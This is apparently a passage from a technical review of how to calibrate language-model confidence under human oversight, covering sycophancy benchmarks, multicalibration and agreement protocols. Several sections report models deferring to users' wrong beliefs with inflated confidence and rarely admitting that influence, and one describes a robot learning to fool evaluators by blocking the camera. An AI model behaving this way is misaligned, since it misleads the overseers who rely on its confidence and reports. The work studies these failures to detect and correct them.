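| Qwen3-14B (general knowledge) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (competition mathematics) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

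Training on filtered labels worked nearly as well as training on correct labels in all three cases, though only the first student did much better than with unfiltered labels. In terms of the earlier derivation, filtering brings P(label | question) closer to P(truth | question) on the questions that remain. About 98% of the trusted labels were right for general knowledge, but only 69% were right on one mathematics dataset.

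These results are for accuracy, and the effect on confidence could be different. The filter tends to keep questions the overseer can answer, so the student practices mostly on questions where the overseer is right. The student could learn a level of confidence that suits those questions and apply it to harder ones, where it is more likely to contradict the overseer. Testing this would require measuring the student's calibration on the questions the filter rejects.

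The trust function also needs correct answers to learn from, although they can come from another dataset. It worked on new datasets in the same format, such as multiple choice, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. It can't be applied directly to human labelers because it uses the overseer's internal state. A version for people would have to rely on things like their stated confidence or their record on similar questions.

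### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

A wrong label can still be informative if someone knows why the labeler gave it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A robot trained directly on these approvals learns to block the camera's view, but a developer who knows what the evaluators believed can treat the approvals as evidence that they value grasping.

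Lang and Forré describe each behavior by how strongly it has certain features, and assume that an evaluator's feedback adds up the value of the features they believe are present. In a simplified version with two features, let G be the value of grasping the ball and N the value of being near it. An evaluator who wrongly believes that a hand near the ball has grasped it gives a score of 1, so G + N = 1. This doesn't determine G or N separately. If the evaluator then sees another video from the side, correctly believes that the hand is near the ball but hasn't grasped it, and gives a score of 0, then N = 0 and G = 1. The developer can now correctly score the behavior in the first video as 0, although the evaluator gave it 1.

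They prove that this works in general if the combinations of features that evaluators believe they see are varied enough to reconstruct every combination that can actually occur. Otherwise, some values remain ambiguous no matter how much feedback the developer collects.

If the associate labels a purchase "no" because of an outdated valuation, the label is poor evidence about the purchase but good evidence about how the mandate applies to a fund with that valuation. Using the label this way requires a record of the facts the associate relied on, as well as the answer and a probability.

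The proposal is still theoretical. It assumes that the developer knows which features evaluators use to think about behavior and what they believed about each behavior, or at least has a model flexible enough to represent those beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could provide such a model, but don't test this. A mistaken model of the evaluator's beliefs could also introduce new errors, for example if it treated a correct objection as a misunderstanding.

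## How a belief stated to the model changes its confidence

In most of the examples so far, the model answered without access to the overseer's belief. When an overseer states a belief, the model should move towards it only as far as the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of this change, so it can distinguish a warranted update from sycophancy.

### The warranted update

The calculation is simplest in log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Let c be the model's confidence in "yes" before the overseer states a belief h, c′ its confidence afterwards, and x the rest of the model's information. Then

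$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \log\frac{P(h \mid \text{yes}, x)}{P(h \mid \text{no}, x)}$$

The last term is the weight of the overseer's view. If the overseer is equally likely to be right whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", with probability a, and errs independently of the model, the weight is log(a/(1 − a)). It is added when the overseer's answer is "yes" and subtracted when it is "no".

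Suppose the model is 90% sure that the fund may buy, which is a log-odds of 2.20, and an associate who is right 82% of the time says "no". Subtracting the associate's log-odds of 1.52 leaves 0.68, or 66%. This is also how often the model was right in the disagreements in the earlier 1,000-question example, so a model that updates correctly becomes conditionally calibrated. The associate can act on the 66% directly, because discounting it further would count the associate's view twice.

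The weight shrinks if the associate's view overlaps with the information the model already has. Suppose that, among folders like this one, the associate says "no" to 60% of forbidden purchases and 30% of permitted ones. The weight is then log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69, and the model should report 82%. If the associate's view adds no information beyond what is in the folder, the model should stay at 90%.

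A drop from 90% to 40% is a shift of 2.6 in log-odds, which would be justified only if the associate were right 93% of the time and erred independently of the model. If the associate is right 82% of the time, the part of the drop beyond what that accuracy justifies is sycophancy. A model that stays at 90% after the associate reports a call to the fund's administrator makes the opposite error of ignoring evidence.

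### Advice of known accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared real updates with this benchmark in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then gave it a fictional second model's answer and accuracy. They then asked each question again, hiding Gemma's first answer in some conditions.

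An ideal observer would switch only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time at much higher confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 96% |

On average across all accuracies, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 percentage points below the ideal after opposing advice, but only 5 points above it after agreeing advice. The ideal calculation assumed independent errors, but the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data, so the advice probably deserved even less weight than the calculation gave it.

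When Gemma's first answer stayed visible, however, its confidence in that answer was 21 points too high even without advice, and still 9 points too high after opposing advice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in which models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. A model may therefore defer too much to an associate who gives an opinion along with the question, and too little to one who objects after it has answered.

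### The three-condition experiment

Researchers usually don't know how much weight a stated belief deserves, but they can ask the model the same questions with no stated belief, a correct one and a wrong one, and score its confidence against reference answers each time.

Pooling the conditions can hide the effect completely. Suppose a model always reports 80% confidence and is right on 80% of questions when the user states no belief, 95% when the user states a correct belief, and 65% when the user states a wrong one. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its pooled ECE is zero. Yet it is 15 points underconfident when the user is right and 15 points overconfident when the user is wrong.

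Separate scores for correct and incorrect beliefs can also mislead. Even an ideal model would look miscalibrated in each condition, because the split depends on the true answer, which the model doesn't have. The table compares two invented models that are both 90% accurate on two-choice questions and always report 90% confidence when no one states a belief. The ideal model gives the right weight to an overseer who is right 82% of the time. The deferential model treats the same overseer as right 99% of the time.

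| Stated belief | Ideal model: right | Ideal model: confidence | Deferential model: right | Deferential model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct | 90% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Wrong | 90% | 70% | 0% | 92% |
| 82% correct, 18% wrong | 90% | 90% | 82% | 98% |

The ideal model is 20 points underconfident when the stated belief is wrong, because it can't distinguish the overseer's mistakes from the overseer's correct beliefs. Once someone has stated a belief, the ideal model's confidence is accurate only over the mix in the last row, where beliefs are wrong as often as the real overseer is. The deferential model is 16 points overconfident on that mix. An analyst should therefore report each condition separately, then weight the two stated-belief conditions by the overseer's actual accuracy and check calibration for each stated belief.

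### Early tests of uncertainty estimates

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, ran an early version of this experiment with simulated users. In one task, models forecast how a partly finished conversation would end. Wrong suggestions from the user lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 45 points, and correct ones raised it by 31. The larger Qwen2 72B lost 21 points and gained 18.

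The Brier score, by contrast, improved by 0.07 to 0.10 when every suggestion was wrong and by 0.12 to 0.13 when every suggestion was correct, but changed by at most about 0.005 when half were correct. The improvement with wrong suggestions probably doesn't mean that the confidence became more informative. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the conversion from raw scores to probabilities for each mix of suggestions, and a model that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. The uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 10%.

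They also proposed a correction called SyRoUP. It extends Platt scaling, a standard method that turns a raw confidence score Z into a probability by fitting a straight line in log-odds. SyRoUP fits a separate line for each type of user behavior u:

$$\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \alpha_u Z + \beta_u$$

The simulated users gave no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, or a suggestion with 20% or 80% confidence. The estimates used the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. When the users were calibrated, so that suggestions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, SyRoUP raised the share of variance in correctness that the estimates explained from about −1% to 5%. A negative value means the estimates were worse than always reporting the average accuracy. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, the share stayed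 near zero.

The method helped mainly when the users' confidence was informative. The categories also leave out whether the user's suggestion matches the model's answer, so the method applies the same correction to agreements and disagreements with the same raw score, even though they can warrant very different levels of confidence.

An overseer is also unlikely to spot the influence by reading the model's reasoning. In a sample of Qwen2's explanations, only 1.5% mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

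### Comparing the user with a third party

If a model treats an opinion purely as evidence, it shouldn't matter much whether the opinion belongs to the user or to someone else who seems equally well informed. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used this idea to study sycophancy without reference answers. They asked models for probabilities about conversation outcomes, moral judgments and cultural norms. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's opinion or the user's. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds towards the stated opinion:

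| Model | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Starting from 50% confidence, the total shifts would take the three models to about 63%, 60% and 54%. Llama and GPT-4o-mini moved by similar amounts, but nearly all of Llama's shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so it could be a response to evidence, though possibly an excessive one.

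Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its final probability should have been. For Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the user's opinion changed the average distance from this target by only 0.004, but that average combines an increase of 0.032 where the model's probability was already too high and a decrease of 0.091 where it was too low. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic, since raising a probability that is already too high must increase the error.

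The target gives the user's opinion no weight, so this measure counts a change in confidence as an error even when a competent user's opinion justifies it. It also tests only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could pass with probabilities that are wrong.

### How often models change their answers

There is more evidence on changed answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test in which seven model families agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 64% of the time on average. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 four-choice questions, with and without a confident wrong claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the expert's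 answer 11% of the time and GPT-5 4%.

Some of GPT-4's switching might have been warranted if the expertise was real. Suppose GPT-4 is 87% sure of its answer, its average confidence when right, and considers the other three options equally likely. If the physician is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of GPT-4's and spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule makes the physician's answer the most likely one, but gives it a probability of only 55%. GPT-4's average confidence in the wrong answers it adopted was 95%, and the gap between this and 55% is better evidence of sycophancy than the switching itself.

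Every user claim in PARROT was wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring them all. GPT-5's result shows that it resists wrong claims, but PARROT didn't test whether it would accept correct ones.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that models generally moved further towards a user's view when the user sounded more certain. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a verdict about 1.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it as when the user leaned away. For Mistral Large 3, the ratio was 3.3. Deferring more to people who sound certain is warranted if they are right more often, but that can't be checked on these dilemmas because they have no reference answers.

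### The Pander Score

The broadest test of recent leading models is the *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026). Botas and colleagues wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one. Other AI models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each response implied. For every claim, the researchers fitted

$$\text{logit}(\text{response}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\text{user})$$

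where logit means log-odds. The score is the average β times 100. If a user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%, a model with a score of 28 might move from 40% to 60%, and one with a score of 70 from about 27% to 73%.

They scored ordinary questions separately from instructions that took the claim for granted. In the fund case, an instruction might be "The fund can buy more of this, so draft the order." They kept only instructions where accuracy clearly mattered to the user or the stakes were high. The August 2026 results for flagship models include:

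| Model | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when given instructions. An overseer who assigns work based on a mistaken belief is therefore less likely to get a warning than one who asks whether the belief is true.

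The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. Botas and colleagues used two models to write the prompts, and every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on questions with one set of prompts than with the other. The choice of judge also changed the instruction scores by 6 to 34 points.

A low score is desirable here because the claims concern public matters on which users are unlikely to know more than the model, and the researchers removed prompts that introduced new evidence. A much higher score can be warranted with other overseers. If "yes" and "no" are initially equally likely, and a calibrated overseer has information independent of the model's, the model should add the overseer's log-odds in full, for a score of 100. A model that never updated would score zero but would fail to use the associate's phone call. Botas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the measure.

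### Training a model to agree

Training that rewards agreement, as human approval sometimes does, could also make a model's confidence less accurate when no one states a belief. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain, and penalizing it for contradicting those answers. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

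This is weak evidence that sycophancy leaves calibration intact. The 95% intervals extended 2 to 3 points on either side of each ECE, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase. The training may also have been too mild. Sahoo notes that the model initially corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and that longer or more direct training would probably have a larger effect.

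More importantly, the test questions contained no stated beliefs, so the test would miss a model that had learned to defer whenever a user expresses an opinion but kept its old confidence the rest of the time. Celebi and colleagues and Sicilia and colleagues both measured large changes in answers when users stated beliefs, a condition Sahoo left out.

A direct test would be to state correct and wrong beliefs to the model before and after training and score its confidence each time. The flagship models above also lack this test. The Pander Score doesn't compare their responses with reference answers, so it can't show whether their confidence is accurate once a user has stated a belief.

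## Correcting confidence separately for each overseer belief

A developer can correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. They collect questions with reference answers, check how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and build a rule for adjusting its confidence on new questions. Ordinary recalibration uses one rule for all questions, so it would change nothing in the 1,000-question example, where the model always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. To remove the 24-point error in disagreements, the rule has to take the overseer's belief into account.

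### The multicalibration algorithm

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a fairness requirement. A lender's model might be calibrated over all applicants, or even over all members of a minority, and still understate the chance that the minority's best-qualified members will repay. A predictor is multicalibrated to a tolerance α if, in every group of a chosen collection and at every level of confidence, the average true chance of the outcome is within α of the reported confidence. The groups can overlap, and the definition exempts up to a share α of each.

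The algorithm checks one group and one range of confidence at a time. If the average confidence there is off by more than the tolerance, it shifts the confidence on all those questions by the difference. It skips combinations with too few questions to measure, and repeats the search until it finds nothing left to correct.

The repetition matters because fixing one group can expose or create an error in another. Suppose the groups in the 1,000-question example are agreements, disagreements and questions about law. There are 200 law questions. The model is right on 98 of the 100 where the overseer agrees and 82 of the 100 where the overseer disagrees. Correcting the largest contribution to the Brier score first gives four steps:

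| Step | Questions corrected | Number | Model right | Change in confidence | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreements | 250 | 165 | 90% to 66% | 0.0144 |
| 2 | Agreements | 750 | 735 | 90% to 98% | 0.0048 |
| 3 | Law questions now at 66% | 100 | 82 | 66% to 82% | 0.0026 |
| 4 | Disagreements still at 66% | 150 | 83 | 66% to 55% | 0.0017 |

Step 3 removes the law questions from the 66% group. The model is right on only 55% of the remaining disagreements, so step 4 has to correct its confidence on those again.

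The process must end because every step brings the confidences closer to the truth. Let x be the current confidence on a question, p the true chance that the answer is right, and δ the average of p − x over the questions being corrected. Shifting them all by δ lowers their average squared distance from the truth by

$$\overline{(p-x)^2}-\overline{(p-x-\delta)^2}=2\delta\,\overline{(p-x)}-\delta^2=\delta^2$$

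If those questions make up a share w of the total, the Brier score falls by wδ². Suppose the algorithm corrects only errors of at least 5 points that affect at least 2% of the questions. Each step then lowers the Brier score by at least 0.00005. The score starts at 0.090 and can't go below zero, so the algorithm takes at most 1,800 steps.

To apply the corrections to new questions, the developer needs a record of them. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to save the corrections in a list and apply them in the order they were made.

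Using the same data for every step can lead to overfitting, because the results of earlier steps determine which questions the algorithm examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any single answer can affect the result. They also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. For any predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose average squared distance from the true chances exceeds the original's by less than 6α.

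### A single pass for belief levels

Levels of overseer belief don't overlap, since the overseer has only one belief about each question. Correcting one level therefore can't disturb another, and a single pass is enough. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe the procedure in their 2023 paper:

1. Split the questions by the overseer's belief.
2. Within each level, sort the questions by the model's confidence and cut them into bins with equal numbers of questions.
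3. Replace every confidence in a bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right or, for yes/no questions, the share that were "yes".

For a new question, the developer looks up the overseer's level and the model's bin and reports the stored share. The 1,000-question example needs only one bin per level, because the model always reports 90%. The corrected confidence is 98% when the overseer agrees and 66% when the overseer disagrees, and the Brier score falls from 0.090 to about 0.071. In Murphy's decomposition, all of the improvement comes from higher resolution, because the reliability error was already zero.

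Sorting by the overseer's actual answer lowers the Brier score further, to about 0.061. This replaces the 66% with the shares found earlier, which are 50% where the model's "yes" contradicts a "no" and 90% where its "no" contradicts a "yes". In the fund case, the model's "may buy" would then come with 50% confidence, so the associate should buy only if a forbidden purchase is no worse than a missed one.

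Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a model is human-aligned to within α if it is multicalibrated over the belief levels, meaning calibrated at each one, to a tolerance of α/2. Their 2023 experiments didn't test whether people make better decisions when the model's confidence is corrected this way, but a later trial did.

### How many questions the correction needs

Their sample-size result is that the procedure succeeds with probability at least 1 − ξ if the number of questions with reference answers is

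$$O\!\left(\frac{|H|}{\alpha^2\,\lambda\,\gamma}\,\log\frac{|H|}{\lambda\,\xi}\right)$$

Here |H| is the number of belief levels, 1/λ is the number of bins in each level, and every level contains at least a share γ of the questions. The O means the formula omits a constant factor.

The smallest cell determines how many answers are needed. A share estimated from n answers is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many answers in every cell. The rarest belief level receives only a share γ of the questions, and these are split among all its bins. Since γ already accounts for the number of levels, the extra factor |H| probably makes the bound larger than necessary.

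With five levels, five bins and a margin of error of about 10 points, each cell needs roughly 100 questions, or 2,500 in total if the levels are equally common. If the rarest level has only 4% of the questions, a random sample would need 12,500. The developer would still need only 2,500 reference answers if it recorded the overseer's belief on all 12,500 questions and then sampled 500 from each level.

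Halving the tolerance multiplies the upper bound on the number of questions by about 45 for the general algorithm, compared with four for the single pass with a fixed number of bins. Because these are upper bounds, the real difference may be smaller.

### What the correction can't do

After the correction, all 250 disagreements in the example have the same 66% confidence. The model is right on 165 of them, but nothing indicates which. An associate who wants as many right answers as possible should follow the model every time, with or without the correction, and will get 900 right. Someone who could tell the 165 from the other 85 would get 985.

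*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a thesis on models that decline to answer when unsure, describes the same limit for ranking errors, which calibration alone can't fix. The correction above ranks agreements over disagreements, but it gives any two disagreements with the same original confidence the same new confidence. Separating them takes more information about each question.

### Using the model's reasoning

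The model's written reasoning is one source of such information. Fedorova and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with four sets of factual and academic questions. They started with a rough score for how likely each answer was to be right. Another language model then read the reasoning and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step. Each of these properties defined a group, as did each topic, and a multicalibration algorithm corrected the scores. The table gives Brier scores on questions the algorithm hadn't used:

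| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One rule for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration accounted for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, depending on the dataset. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%. The reasoning groups were more useful than the topic groups on three of the four datasets.

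The method needs only a stable relationship between features of the written reasoning and the model's errors, so it can work even if the reasoning isn't an honest account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues keep the corrected scores out of the model's training so that training doesn't reward the model for disguising its reasoning.

The researchers didn't record any overseer's beliefs, but a developer could add those as further groups. The researchers prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if those groups carry information about the errors that the existing groups don't. Even then, an improvement isn't guaranteed. When the model disagrees with the overseer, it would be interesting to know whether it seriously considered the overseer's answer before rejecting it.

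Questions can also be grouped by language. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found that LLaMA3 had an average ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in 14 other languages, where it was underconfident. Any single rule that corrected the other languages would make calibration in English worse. For each language, their method chooses which of the model's internal layers to read confidence from, then fits a separate correction. It improved calibration in all eight model families they tested. Separate rules probably matter less for a model like Aya, which was overconfident in both English and the other languages.

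### When one rule is enough

The most extensive test of multicalibration gives reasons not to use it by default. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups, and judged each method by the calibration error in the worst group.

On tables of personal data, such as income and credit records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in each group too. Multicalibration rarely helped these models and sometimes hurt them. On a medical spending survey, the original algorithm lowered a simple neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5% without reducing its worst-group error. One reason is that the algorithm needs data that the developer could otherwise use for training.

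Results on images and text were better, and the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. But isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a single non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, was sometimes just as good. For a model that detected toxic comments, multicalibration cut the worst-group error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. Multicalibration did better for a model that classified product reviews, cutting the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.078. The largest model had 90 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites these findings and attributes part of the difficulty to the algorithms repeatedly rounding confidences to a fixed set of values.

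We shouldn't conclude that ordinary recalibration is enough for disagreements. Hansen and colleagues defined their groups by features of the data, such as age or words in a review, and a model can learn to be calibrated on features it has access to. It usually doesn't have access to the overseer's belief. Hansen and colleagues also deliberately avoided groups based on the model's mistakes, since any imperfect model is miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. Disagreements come close to being such a group. In the 1,000-question example, they contain 85% of the model's errors but only 18% of its right answers. But an overseer can identify a disagreement, unlike a mistake, before anyone knows the truth.

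A developer can choose between a single correction rule and separate rules for each overseer belief by fitting both and comparing them on new questions. If the separate rules don't improve the Brier score or the gap in disagreements, the single rule is better because it needs less data.

### When the belief is unknown or the overseer changes

Sometimes the overseer hasn't answered by the time the model has to report its confidence. The developer could train a second model to predict the overseer's belief, but the errors in those predictions carry over into the correction. Suppose the second model flags 250 of the 1,000 questions as likely disagreements, and 150 of them really are. If the flag provides no other information, the results are:

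| Prediction | Questions | Real disagreements | Corrected confidence | Overconfidence if the overseer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 250 | 150 | 79% | 13 points |
| Agreement | 750 | 100 | 94% | 28 points |

In the 100 disagreements that the second model missed, the correction has made the overconfidence slightly worse than the original 24 points.

Preparing both numbers in advance is safer. The software would store "98% if the overseer agrees, 66% if not" and show the matching one after the overseer answers. If no overseer forms a belief, the original 90% is accurate.

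A correction also applies only to the overseers it was derived from. The 66% was right for an overseer with 82% accuracy, but the figure would be 32% for one with 95% accuracy whose errors were independent of the model's. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns more generally that recalibration needs fresh, representative data and may need redoing when conditions change. The same overseers can also change over time, for example as they learn from the model. Fedorova and colleagues suggest algorithms that update the correction as new answers arrive, but this works only if someone keeps determining the correct answers.

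### When reference answers are scarce

With few reference answers, a correction can do more harm than good. If n answers give the new confidence for a cell, its expected squared error is acc(1 − acc)/n, while the squared error of the old confidence is gap². The correction therefore helps on average only if

$$n > \frac{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Four answers would be enough to expect some improvement from correcting the 24-point gap in disagreements, but a 5-point gap at the same accuracy would require 90. A developer with little data should therefore use very few cells and concentrate on large errors.

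Imperfect labels can also help if their error rate is known. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* uses such labels to measure and correct calibration errors within groups, without a separate set of clean answers. Suppose labelers judge the 250 disagreements and are wrong at random 10% of the time. Correcting for these mistakes raises the margin of error from 6 points to about 7.5. As with adjudicators, this works only if the 10% error rate holds for disagreements in particular.

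### Correcting confidence without reference answers

In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit their correction without reference answers. They assume that a weaker but well-calibrated model is available, and look for contradictions between the two models' confidences. In their example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double. The stronger model gives 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model always gives 50%. If the weaker model is calibrated, half of the investments double, so the stronger model's estimates must be too low on average.

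The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here raises the two forecasts to 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the truth is, as long as the weaker model is calibrated. Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two models can't both be calibrated.

They tested the method on three small language models. Training a model to follow instructions tends to make it more accurate but overconfident, so they used each model's earlier version, from before that training, as the calibrated reference. The table shows ECE on the MMLU-Redux benchmark, along with results for temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales confidence using labeled answers:

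| Model | Original | Corrected without labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The method performed better than temperature scaling for two of the models but much worse for LLaMA. Kong and colleagues attribute the LLaMA result to the model's earlier version, whose confidence was low unusually often, making it less informative. They recommend checking the reference on a small labeled set when there is no other reason to trust it. The method also becomes impractical for open-ended questions, because the calculation grows with the number of possible answers.

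It wouldn't help with the disagreements in the 1,000-question example. If the overseer takes the place of the weaker model and always reports 82% confidence, both the overseer and the model are calibrated overall. There is then no contradiction to remove, and the model would still report 90% confidence on the disagreements, where it is right 66% of the time.

The same assumption still lets us estimate the 66%. If both are calibrated overall, their average confidences equal their accuracies, 90% and 82%, and the exact formula for two-choice questions needs only those accuracies and the share of questions on which they disagree. The estimate requires no reference answers, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumption. If the model's true accuracy is 88% instead of 90%, the result drops by 4 points, or by 10 points if disagreements make up only 10% of the questions.

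## Calibration over repeated exchanges between model and overseer

So far the model and overseer have each had at most one chance to respond to the other. But the associate could answer the model's 90% with their own probability, the model could revise its forecast, and so on. The two might eventually agree, but they could still be wrong.

### Aumann's theorem and its demands

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesian reasoners who share a prior (the probabilities they hold before getting any evidence) can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability for a claim, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither knows the other's evidence. Announcing the probabilities once is rarely enough, because each announcement is new evidence. The reasoners have to keep announcing revised probabilities until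 neither probability changes.

Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two reasoners can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging a number of messages at most proportional to 1/(δε²). This bound holds however much the two reasoners know.

One of Aaronson's examples shows how little this resembles ordinary conversation. Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to move to perhaps 10% or 15%, but an ideal Alice expects him to move to 90% on average, because her 90% already takes his 5% into account.

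The reasoners also need implausible abilities. If the relevant knowledge consists of n yes/no facts, their prior must cover 2ⁿ possible states of the world. Aaronson describes how reasoners with limited computing power could imitate ideal ones, but the time required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1. The reasoners must also share a prior. According to *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), agents without a common prior may need a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states to establish one.

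### Conversation calibration

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues replace the ideal reasoners with a condition that anyone can check against records. The model and overseer work through a long series of cases. In each case, they take turns giving forecasts, starting with the model, until two successive forecasts are within ε of each other. Both then learn the true answer.

Let p_k be the forecast in round k. A party is conversation calibrated if, in each of its rounds and among the cases that last that long,

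$$P(\text{yes} \mid p_k,\, p_{k-1}) = p_k$$

Calibration over repeated exchanges applies cross-calibration one round at a time. Each party's forecasts must be accurate given the other party's latest forecast, but need not be accurate given the whole conversation. An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, so it is strictly weaker than the assumptions of Aumann's theorem.

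In this invented example, a model rates 1,000 proposed purchases as 90% likely to be permitted, and the parties stop when they are within 10 points:

| Round | Forecast of "may buy" | Cases | Permitted | Average squared error over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 0.090 |
| 2, associate | 98% | 750 | 735 | 0.071 |
| | 66% | 250 | 165 | |
| 3, model | 90% | 100 | 90 | 0.061 |
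| | 50% | 150 | 75 | |

The associate's 98% is close enough to the model's 90% to settle 750 cases. In the other 250, the associate had concluded "no", weighs that against the model's 90%, and replies 66%. The model then rereads the clause on concentrated positions and finds good support for the purchase in 100 of these cases and real doubt in 150. The associate has nothing to add and repeats the model's figure in round 4, which settles the rest. Both parties are conversation calibrated. For example, when the associate has just replied 66% and the model answers 50%, half of the purchases are permitted.

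### Why disagreements run out

Disagreements run out for the same reason that the multicalibration algorithm stops: every correction lowers the squared error. If a calibrated party moves at least ε away from the other's latest forecast in at least a share δ of cases, the average squared error falls by at least ε²δ. Squared error can't start above 1 or end below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. That is the core of Collina and colleagues' main theorem. If both parties are conversation calibrated, then over a long enough series they come within ε on all but a share δ of cases after at most

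$$K = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. Their forecasts also end up more accurate on average than either party's initial ones, and the longer the conversations last, the larger the guaranteed improvement.

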